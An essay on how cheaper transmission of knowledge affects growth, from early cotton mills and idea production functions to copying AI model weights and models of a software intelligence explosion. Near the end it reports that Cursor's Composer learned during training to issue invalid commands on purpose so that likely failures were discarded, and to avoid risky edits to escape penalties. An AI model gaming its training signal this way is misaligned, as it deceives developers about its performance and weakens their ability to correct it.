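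France shows that even good access to books and machines may not bring quick results. French readers had one of the largest collections of technical books in the world. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer compared the country's mechanised cotton-spinning mills around 1800 with those around 1840. The early mills differed widely in productivity, and many did very badly with the new machines. Productivity rose a great deal over the following decades, mostly because the worst mills disappeared.

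The researchers argue that the machines required a new way of organising work. People had spun cotton at home, so mill owners had to learn how to run a factory by trial and error. Metalworking and papermaking already took place in larger workshops, and they did not have cotton's concentration of very unproductive plants that later vanished. Manuals could have spread knowledge of how to run a good mill once it existed, but around 1800 much of it had not yet been worked out.

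By the time Japan built its mills, other countries had solved many of these problems. In 1910, Japanese mills produced 96 percent as much per unit of capital as British mills in spinning and 98 percent as much in weaving, according to figures from Clark that Juhász and colleagues cite. Chinese mills reached 79 percent in spinning and 66 percent in weaving. Serguey Braguinsky found that Japanese cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive and more profitable in the 1890s. They also mixed different kinds of cotton and employed more women. Those engineers had studied British manuals, and Japan's new technical colleges also sent students to work for long periods in mines and companies. The mills may have needed both the reading and the practical experience, although more profitable mills could also better afford an engineer.

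### How long did technologies take to spread?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones and computers. They used data from 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

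The cost of getting knowledge cannot explain all of these delays. People in a country may know how a railway works but lack the money to build one, or have too few passengers to pay for it. Incomes, schooling and trade also grew over the same two centuries in which knowledge became cheaper to pass on, so the faster spread of newer technologies has several possible causes.

Mechanised cotton spinning took far longer than average to reach much of the world. British inventors developed the main spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s. In 1911, after well over a century of printed descriptions, machine exports and travelling mechanics, Britain and the United States still had 61 percent of the world's factory spindles. The poorer countries outside the main industrial regions had 22 percent, although most of the world's people lived there.

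## Does cheaper transmission raise the growth rate for good, or only once?

Cheaper transmission raises the growth rate for good only if it keeps people inventing faster as ideas accumulate. Most of the evidence points to a one-time gain. But that gain can take more than a century to arrive, and for most of history it could also compound, because better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas.

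### An equation for new ideas

Economists describe invention with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = d × L^m × A^p

L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually measure A by the productivity they make possible. The researchers' efficiency is d, which rises with better transmission, for instance when a chemist can find out what others have tried in an afternoon instead of a month. The exponent m is 1 if twice as many researchers have twice as many new ideas, and lower if they often duplicate one another's work. The exponent p is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people have already found the easy ones.

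Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = d × L^m / A^(1−p)

If p is below 1, growth slows as A rises unless L^m rises just as fast as A^(1−p). When the number of researchers grows at a rate n, growth therefore settles at

long-run growth rate = m × n / (1 − p)

This formula doesn't contain d. Doubling d doubles the growth rate at first, but the faster rise in A then brings growth back to its old rate. By that time A^(1−p) must be twice what it would have been, so A is higher by a factor of 2^(1/(1−p)). That factor is 4 if p is 0.5, 2 if p is 0, and 1.26 if p is −2. Similarly, in the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), research efficiency affects the level of output and the path towards it, while lasting growth depends on population growth.

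If p is exactly 1, A drops out of the equation for the growth rate, and doubling d doubles growth for good. If p is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, rules out this case. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the 19th century. With p above 1, it should have risen by even more in the 20th, but it did not.

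### How long a one-time gain can last

The table shows the annual growth of A if the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, m is 1, and d suddenly doubles.

| p | Before | Just after | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Eventual gain in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 4 times |
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 2 times |
| −2 | 0.33% | 0.67% | 0.48% | 0.41% | 0.36% | 1.26 times |

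In all three cases, half of the eventual gain, measured in log points, arrives within about 53 years and nine-tenths within about 200. The gain arrives more slowly when the number of researchers grows slowly. World population grew by about 0.25 percent a year in the 16th century, according to the estimates Kremer uses. If the number of inventive people grew at that rate, half of the gain from printing would have taken more than 210 years to arrive. Even perfect records of invention from 1450 to 1650 might therefore not have shown whether the rise in the growth rate was temporary.

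Repeated improvements can also keep growth high for as long as they continue. If d doubled every century, it would rise by about 0.7 percent a year, which would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if p were 0. But copying and sending a text already cost almost nothing, so further gains would have to come from other steps, such as finding and learning.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

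*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares U.S. productivity growth with the amount of research behind it. The paper roughly estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated men. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, that number rose 23-fold, yet productivity growth fell by nearly half. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

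They found similar declines in narrower fields. By the time of their study, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years (Moore's law) took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each clinical trial on cancer saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. That figure had risen in the decade before 1985, so ideas can become easier to find for a while.

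The decline also appears in case studies of single products, such as corn and computer chips, so it isn't just the result of researchers spreading out over more products, each improving as easily as before.

Bloom and colleagues also estimated how strongly accumulated ideas slow growth. Their estimates, which assume that m is 1, correspond to the following values of p.

| Field | p | Eventual gain in A from doubling d |
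|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.8 | 32 times |
| US firms, measured by sales | −0.1 | 1.9 times |
| US economy | −2.4 | 1.23 times |
| Corn yields | −3.5 to −6.2 | 1.10 to 1.17 times |

If chip density doubles every two years, chips that are 32 times denser are only ten years ahead of schedule. A 23 percent gain in productivity across the economy equals about 14 years of growth at 1.5 percent. In both cases, doubling d would be valuable, but progress would then continue at the old rate.

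The telephone, the photocopier and the internet all spread in the decades when research productivity fell. They may have helped researchers a great deal, but not enough to make up for the growing difficulty of research. If so, p is even lower than these estimates suggest, because the estimates attribute the whole decline to accumulated ideas and allow for no improvement in d. A p of 1 is hard to reconcile with this history, since more researchers and cheaper communication should then both have raised the growth rate.

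Part of the result depends on what counts as a new idea. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, a benchmark that the commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions. The choice matters enormously for computer chips, whose density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Each researcher added far more transistors per chip at the end of that period than at the beginning, even though the percentage gain per researcher fell. The choice matters less for the whole economy, where productivity roughly tripled, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell by a factor of about 13.

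The assumption that m is 1 also matters. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which found that additional research effort brings fairly strongly diminishing returns. If m is 0.5, the same American figures imply a p of about −1, and doubling d would eventually raise productivity by 41 percent instead of 23. If m is as low as 0.2, p is about −0.1 and the gain is 87 percent. In both cases, p remains well below 1.

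Other estimates of p are much higher. An earlier meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which implies a p not far below 1. The estimates listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.02 to 1.44. Many studies in this literature measure ideas by patents, and a country can produce patents at a steady rate while each one contributes less to productivity. Estimates based on productivity are more relevant to economic growth, although productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research.

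Research may also have become less productive for reasons other than a shortage of easy ideas. *Against the burden of knowledge* suggests that scientific institutions may be wasting their extra money, or that new ideas face more obstacles before they become products. That would be more hopeful, since people can reform institutions. Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. But unless such a reform changed p, it would raise the level but growth would eventually return to its old rate, as it would after raising d.

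### The burden of knowledge

Researchers have to learn what others already know before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Inventors can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly. Either way, each can do less alone, so they rely more on teams. Bloom and colleagues summarise his evidence as showing that inventors have become older when they first patent and that research teams have grown. An earlier version of the paper (Jones 2005) also argues that doctorates have become longer because there is more to learn.

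In Mesoudi's model of cultural evolution, too, learning takes up more and more of a lifetime. But longer training can explain only a little of the fall in research productivity. A scientist who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five of 40 working years, or 12.5 percent, which is far less than a 41-fold decline. Narrow expertise could be more damaging, because a specialist may never learn about an idea from another field that would have solved their problem.

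Faster learning would help with both. If the scientist's training took five years instead of ten, research time would rise from 35 years to 40, a one-time gain of about 14 percent. But the burden would grow again unless learning kept getting faster, as quickly as the amount to learn increased.

### When growth comes from learning from others

In some models, people make progress mainly by copying one another, so cheaper transmission might have a lasting effect. In *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, Lucas and Moll (2014) assume that everyone divides their time between producing goods and looking for better ideas. From time to time, a person who is looking meets someone at random and, if that person is more productive, copies them and becomes equally productive.

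The growth rate in this model equals the average rate of meetings times a number that measures how unequal productivity is among the most productive people. Lucas and Moll set this number at 0.5, based on the spread of American earnings. Growth of 2 percent a year then requires an average of 0.04 meetings per person a year, or one every 25 years. If cheaper communication doubled the average rate of meetings, growth would double to 4 percent a year and stay there.

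This result depends on the assumption that good ideas never run out. However productive a person becomes, somebody else is always far better. Taken literally, this means that all future knowledge already exists in someone's head. In a village of 100 people, everyone would eventually learn the best villager's methods and growth would stop. More frequent meetings would only make it stop sooner. Lucas and Moll show that a small flow of new discoveries can replace the assumption, but each discovery must then be able to surpass everything known before, and this potential must not decline as knowledge advances.

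In *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, Buera and Oberfield (2020) assume that copying is less powerful. In their model, a producer combines an insight from someone else with an original contribution of random quality. Better insights lead to better ideas, but less than proportionally, because very good methods are harder to improve on. The stock of knowledge then follows the same kind of equation as before, with a p between 0 and 1. More frequent ideas have "level effects rather than growth effects".

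In Buera and Oberfield's model, opening a country to trade exposes its producers to better methods and raises growth only temporarily, though the effect can last decades. They estimate that changes in trade costs, including their effect on learning, account for more than a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan between 1962 and 2000. The model's estimate depends on how much producers learn from the goods they see, which is hard to measure directly.

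### When more ideas meant more people

For most of history, new ideas also increased the number of researchers, an effect the equation does not yet include. A better plough fed more people, and some of their children became inventors. Kremer's model assumes that population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people.

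A 1 percent rise in A then increases the flow of new ideas by about p + 3m percent. If this is more than 1 percent, growth accelerates. Kremer estimates that p is 0.4 and m is 1.2, for a total of 4. With m at 1, growth accelerates whenever p is above −2. The American estimate of −2.4 is slightly below that threshold, so if Kremer is right about the past, new ideas were probably easier to find then.

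A one-time gain can compound under these conditions. Suppose a population of 100 million initially grows by 0.05 percent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. It reaches 200 million after 1,000 years and 400 million after another 500. If cheaper transmission raises the starting population to 110 million and has no other effect, the population is 10 percent larger at first, 22 percent larger after 1,000 years and 57 percent larger after 1,500. Permanently doubling d would have an even larger effect, because every later advance would take half as long.

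World population grew faster as it became larger. In Kremer's figures, it grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from then until 1600. By the 1960s the rate was 2 percent.

Kremer also compared regions that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region, comprising Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. But there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. Kremer set the rate of invention in the simplest version of his model to match the largest region's population density in 1500.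 The model then implied a density of 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with 0.36 in his sources.

This feedback has weakened greatly in modern times. As people became richer, they had fewer children and population growth slowed, so better technology no longer automatically produces more potential inventors. A one-time improvement in transmission should therefore have a smaller long-run effect now than it would have had in 1500. The effect should also arrive sooner, because research effort has grown much faster than populations used to. At the rate American research effort has grown since the 1930s, half of the gain would arrive in about 12 years.

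### Fitting curves to a million years

The economist Robin Hanson suggests that growth accelerated in a few jumps instead of continuously. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In his preferred fit, the economy passed through three growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate.

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
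|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry is so late because Hanson's curve makes the change from farming very gradual. Neither writing nor printing begins a new mode. But he allowed for only a few modes, and his curves leave out fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so the effect of either invention might not show up.

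Hanson suggests that industrial growth may have come from a new way of spreading knowledge. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. World output later reached a similar pace. He writes that the older economy may have depended on seeds and tools spreading from place to place, and the newer one on networks of specialists who exchange knowledge. If so, a change in transmission raised the growth rate for a very long time. The evidence is weak, as Hanson says. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so one could find some measure of science to match almost any modern growth rate.

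The data are a problem for both Hanson and Kremer. Hanson took most of his output series from DeLong (1998), who calculated early output largely from population estimates. For the period before 200 BC, those estimates are based on archaeology and anthropology, with no censuses to check them against. One estimate for around 5000 BC is about eight times as high as the others. Kremer points out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found, because a population whose size is underestimated will seem to grow quickly afterwards. But the errors may not be random if the estimators filled gaps with similar assumptions. An average over thousands of years also can't show whether growth was steady or came in bursts followed by collapses.

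A close fit is also weak evidence for a particular curve. Hanson's three modes differ from the data by an average of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single accelerating curve, but his version has more adjustable parameters. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended an accelerating population curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson also extrapolated. He calculated that output would double every one to three weeks if another mode followed the pattern of the earlier ones, and by one method the change should have come in 1976 or 1996. His curve also implied that world economic growth would speed up around 2020 as industry became dominant. Since he wrote, world output has instead grown by roughly 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it about every 23 years.

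## How does copying a model's weights differ from earlier ways of passing on skill?

By the time most people had internet access, a text cost almost nothing to copy and send, but readers still had to learn from it. Copying a model's weights removes that step for machines. A trained neural network stores its skill as a list of numbers, and any suitable computer with the list can immediately do what the original does. Ordinary software already allowed this for skills that a programmer could spell out step by step, such as calculating interest, and copying weights extends it to skills that nobody can fully describe, such as writing a tactful letter.

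### A skill stored as a file

A neural network turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into numbers. It multiplies these by its weights and adds up the results, many times, until it produces an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training compares each prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make the error smaller.

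Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, described a tiny language model from 1985 that held everything it had learned in its weights. According to the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the model stored no sentences, yet it could correctly complete some that it had never seen.

After training, developers can save the weights as a file. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second, sending it takes

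8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. If a specialist doctor needs ten years of study and practice, that is about 400,000 times as long.

The doctor's ten years are more comparable to the original training of the model, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. But training another doctor takes another ten years, while another copy of the model takes only 13 minutes. Each copy can also be copied. If every computer with the file sends it to one more in each round, there are 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or 2 hours and 13 minutes, and more than a million after twenty. The last copy is identical to the first, so the loss from copying in Henrich's formula for the growth of a skill would be zero.

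Companies already build on one another's weights. Cursor, which makes programming software, based its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Cursor got Kimi's skills without repeating Moonshot's training, then trained the model further on programming tasks. However, the weights did not contain Moonshot's expertise in building such models, so Cursor's engineers still needed to know how to train one.

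### Which costs each medium cut

The table shows roughly how each medium changed the five costs of passing on knowledge, compared with what people had before.

| Medium | Setting down | Copying | Carrying | Finding | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Large cut: people can explain as well as demonstrate | Small cut: listeners can repeat what they remember | Small cut: a messenger can memorise it | Small cut: people can ask around | Some cut: a teacher can correct mistakes |
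| Writing | Large cut: a record outlasts memory | Little change: scribes copy by hand | Large cut | Some cut: lists and indexes | Little change: readers must also learn the script |
| Print | Little change | Large cut | Little change: books are heavy | Some cut: more copies nearby | Small cut: pupils need not take dictation |
| Internet | Little change | Almost free | Almost free | Large cut: search engines | Small cut: videos and online teachers |
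| Weight copying | Large cut for skills that training can capture | Almost free | Almost free | Little change: users must still choose and check a model | Removed for the copy, but not for people |

Copying a model's weights can pass on tacit skill because a model can learn a skill from enough examples, without anyone explaining it. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that scientific papers follow many conventions that even experienced authors have never consciously formulated. Newcomers usually pick these up by reading many papers and trying to write their own. Large models have learned nearly all such conventions from the texts. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to do something similar inside companies by codifying local knowledge that used to be inseparable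 from the people who had it.

Training can capture only skills that leave traces in the data, and a potter's sense of when the clay is about to collapse leaves few traces in text. People also can't learn a skill by reading a model's weights. A hospital that installs a copy of a diagnostic model can use the model's diagnoses, but installing it doesn't make the hospital's doctors better at diagnosis.

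### What copying leaves

Copying a model's weights is cheap, but running the copies may not be, because each one needs chips. If a chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, holding a terabyte of weights takes at least five chips, and a thousand separate copies would need at least 5,000. One set of chips can serve many users at once, but only up to a limit.

Copying also doesn't make it easier to add new knowledge to a model. If the original lacks information about a drug approved last month, so does every copy, and somebody has to supply it or train the model again.

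Identical copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose three doctors each miss one tumour in 20. If all three check every scan and their mistakes are unrelated, they will all miss the same tumour only once in 8,000 cases. Three copies of a model with the same error rate may all miss it in nearly one case in 20. Real doctors share some blind spots, and models often produce their answers partly at random, so the difference would be smaller in practice. But a single correction can reach everyone, as with a misprint in an early printed book, because developers can send a corrected model to all its users.

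### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton thinks that exact copying may make digital computers better than brains at acquiring knowledge. His abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) compares digital computers with analog machines, which could exploit the quirks of their own hardware and use very little power. But what an analog machine learned would work only on its own hardware and would be lost with it. A younger machine could acquire the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Brains have the same limitation because no two are alike. Digital computers need more energy and more precise manufacturing, but many of them can run exactly the same weights.

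Copying a model's weights also lets the copies learn from one another's experience. Suppose two copies both start with a certain weight at 0.50. One studies chemistry and would raise the weight by 0.04, while the other studies law and would lower it by 0.02. The average change is an increase of 0.01, so both set the weight to 0.51. They do the same for every other weight and repeat the process many times. Each copy learns from both subjects although it has read about only one. Unlike two people's brains, the copies can be averaged this way because they start out identical, so a given weight does the same job in each.

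In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits each time they average their weights. A person who speaks one sentence every five seconds transmits about 20 bits a second. The 10-gigabit-per-second line in the earlier example is 500 million times as fast.

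This comparison measures data, not useful knowledge. A short message like "The bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole route because the driver already knows the roads. An update to a trillion weights may contain far less useful information than its size suggests, since many of the changes are tiny or reflect chance. The amount of knowledge in large chatbots is better evidence for Hinton's argument. He thinks pooling is one reason they contain thousands of times more knowledge than any one person has.

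### Copied workers or a new kind of library?

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers what copying would mean for companies. He assumes that AI can do basically anything a person can, and is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

Companies now have to find and train skilled workers one at a time. Patel imagines Google running a million AI engineers with the skill, judgment and tacit knowledge of its best people. The company would pay to train the model once, however many copies it made, so it could afford much deeper training. If teaching a model every system in the company cost $50 million, that would be $5,000 per copy for 10,000 copies. The company could also copy a whole team that works well together, or fill every management job with copies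 of its chief executive. A central model could absorb what all the copies learned. The company's output would then be limited by computing power rather than the supply of talent.

Patel also expects the huge number of AI workers to produce more innovations, and quotes Henrich on how societies act as collective brains. But Henrich's formula depends on variation in people's results, and a million copies that all try the same thing would be no more inventive than one. To benefit from their numbers, the copies would need different tasks, information or instructions, or enough randomness.

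Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, see today's models as successors to writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have accumulated, rather than as workers in the making. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of letters by earlier applicants. The model also condenses and reorganises this material, much as a market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know. This loses detail, and the model tends to be least accurate about things that are rare in its training data. Farrell and colleagues worry that this could make culture more uniform, although they think people could design models to bring out different perspectives.

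Shalizi, one of the paper's authors, compares large models to library card catalogues. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who used "intelligence" for an ability that dies with its owner and "intellect" for what a society has stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. Shalizi thinks models offer access to stored intellect, and he denies that they reason or plan.

Patel agrees with Farrell and colleagues that models can pass on more than explicit facts, but they disagree about what another copy adds. Patel thinks of a copy as another researcher, who might discover something new. Farrell and colleagues think of it as another copy of a library catalogue, which can serve more readers but won't discover anything.

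Part of the disagreement is about timing. Patel describes future AI, and Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day investigate the world and revise its beliefs as people do. But they argue that making large models bigger won't turn them into such systems. Farrell and Shalizi defended this view again in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

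Machines can discover things that nobody taught them. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Without any records of human games, it rediscovered human strategies and then surpassed them. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, but it rose suddenly after an earlier version, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and neither program was a language model.

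Cursor's Composer is a closer test because it is a language model that also learns from the results of its actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it found a way to cheat during training. The company was discarding any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. This behavior is hard to describe as a summary of what people had written. Farrell and colleagues give a good account of what models learn from human texts, but a weaker one of what they learn by trial and error.

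### Do models share what they learn at work?

Most models in use don't yet pool their experience the way Hinton and Patel describe because, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, developers freeze a leading model's weights when they release it. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. One reason for caution about updating weights after release is that repeated updates from users could make a model forget its original training.

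Freezing a model's weights has disadvantages. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that repeats a mistake even after a user has corrected it a hundred times. But lessons kept in notes are easier to control, because developers can delete a harmful document but have no reliable way to remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights.

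Models whose weights are frozen therefore pass on what they learn at work much as people do, in writing. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel compares this to a line of students learning the saxophone. The first tries to play, then writes down advice for the next student, who has also never played and reads it before trying. Patel doubts that AI can do whole jobs as well as people while it depends on such notes.

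Notes should work better between copies of a model than between people, because the copies have the same background and vocabulary. Notes may be enough for facts, such as a team's rules for naming files. If a model could also keep six months of work in context at once, it might be able to do many jobs without any change to its weights.

Some companies do update the weights from everyday use. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts the weights and tests the new version before release. In a comparison of versions, the improved model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

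These gains are modest, but they show that a model can pass on lessons from one user's work to everyone else. Cursor gathers records from the running copies and trains one new version, whereas in Hinton's example each copy learns separately and the copies then average their weights. Cursor's method can also spread bad habits. Composer once learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the scoring.

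In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel suggests that if models learned on the job as people do, combining the experience of all their copies might cause an "intelligence explosion" even without better algorithms. A 2026 forum post, *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, argues that such on-the-job learning may be closer than many researchers assume, provided existing techniques also work at a larger scale.

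## How much could weight copying speed up the growth of AI capabilities?

AI development has probably already gained most of the benefit that weight copying alone can provide, because developers have always been able to copy a trained network. A much larger gain is possible if the copies do AI research and pool what they learn. Plausible estimates of that gain range from a one-time advance worth less than a year of progress to growth that keeps accelerating.

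### Two simple ceilings

Suppose a research project takes ten months, and people spend three of them passing on knowledge by reading, explaining and training newcomers. If all of that took no time, the project would take seven months, so progress would be 1.4 times as fast. In general, if passing on knowledge takes a share s of the time,

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Eliminating the time spent transmitting knowledge would make progress 2 times as fast if that time is 50% of the total, and 10 times as fast if it is 90%. Most of this gain can come well before that time reaches zero. If the share is 30%, cutting the time to a tenth makes progress 1.37 times as fast.

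It is hard to choose s, the share of time spent passing on knowledge. For AI models, it is already close to zero. If a model takes three months to train and 13 minutes to copy over a fast line, copying takes about 0.01 percent of the time, and making it instant would save almost no time. The share is much larger for the people who build the models, but copying weights doesn't teach them anything, so they benefit only if copies take over some of their work. The formula doesn't cover that case because it assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before.

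The length of a career gives a second ceiling. Someone who trains for 25 years and then works for 40 could work for all 65, or 1.6 times as long, if training took no time. This is the same formula with s at 25/65, or 38 percent. The calculation leaves out a great deal, since a company can copy its best model instead of an average one and start a thousand copies on the same day. But it also ignores the chips that each copy needs for as long as it works.

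### Why not extrapolate from printing?

Book prices fell by about two-thirds in the first half-century of printing, and cities with early presses then grew by about 21 percent more than similar cities. Sending a model's weights takes about one 400,000th of the time it takes to train a doctor. If each threefold cut in transmission time had the same effect as the fall in book prices, a 400,000-fold cut would multiply the outcome by about nine, and a cut to zero would multiply it by infinity.

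Something else, such as the time experiments take, must become the limit long before that. The historical estimates can't show where the limit lies, because none covers a fall in cost nearly that large. They also measure things like city growth and patents, not how fast machines improve. And in every case, people still had to learn from what they received.

### Copies as researchers

The idea production function can model both a one-time gain in efficiency and a growing number of researchers. Suppose first that better transmission makes AI researchers twice as efficient in a one-time gain. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the growth of research staff at leading AI laboratories at 0.86 log points a year, which doubles it about every ten months. If twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas, doubling their efficiency has the same effect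 as doubling their number. AI would therefore end up about ten months ahead of schedule and then progress at the old rate. Half of that lead would arrive in about seven months.

This estimate breaks down if AI models become researchers, because better software then increases the number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the number of copies as

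copies = software efficiency × computing power / computing power needed per copy

Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 copies of an AI model. If the copies find a way to run themselves with half the computing power, the same chips can run 2,000, which then look for the next improvement. But the next improvement is harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, which are the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if this number is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

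The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year, the number of chips stays the same, and copies do all the research without duplicating one another's work.

| Returns to research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8.2 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

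Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency, 0.92 log points a year, by the growth of research staff. Tadepalli also lists other central estimates, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Returns of 1.07 technically produce this kind of self-sustaining acceleration, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, but in the table they save less than two years in ten. Returns of 2 would have a much larger effect, and the data are compatible with both values.

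Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast software efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's preferred measure is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which implies a threefold improvement every year. The research group Epoch AI has found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. These figures overstate the improvement in software, because cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower prices, but the wide range shows how much the estimate depends on the test.

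### Work that copies can't do

The basic equation implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, running a million copies of a model may not help if the model can't think of a good research question.

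Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The human tasks limit total research output even with unlimited chips, but the limit is less strict if extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. For example, a laboratory short of good research questions might partly compensate by testing more mediocre ones. The table gives the highest possible speed-up with a fixed number of human researchers.

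| Share of research that AI can do | If extra work can't make up for a shortage | If it partly can, as Tadepalli assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |

The middle column uses the bottleneck formula, with s replaced by the share of tasks that AI can do. The right-hand column relaxes the formula by allowing a modest ability to work around a shortage, which raises the ceiling from 10 to 370 when AI can do nine-tenths of the work. Reaching such a ceiling would require a huge number of copies, and a model that learns new tasks doesn't increase their number.

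Growth can therefore keep accelerating only if AI takes over new tasks quickly and does its existing tasks more efficiently. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to measure how quickly AI takes over new tasks. METR estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could still do.

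At that pace, AI would take over about 92 percent of the remaining human work every year, which seems too fast. The estimate relies on 96 software and research tasks that testers could set, time and score. Deciding what to study is much harder to test and may be among the last things AI learns to do well.

Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for inputs that nobody has measured well. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the runs. This result is more robust, but it could also change if AI takes over tasks more slowly than METR's data suggest.

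### Can better thinking replace experiments?

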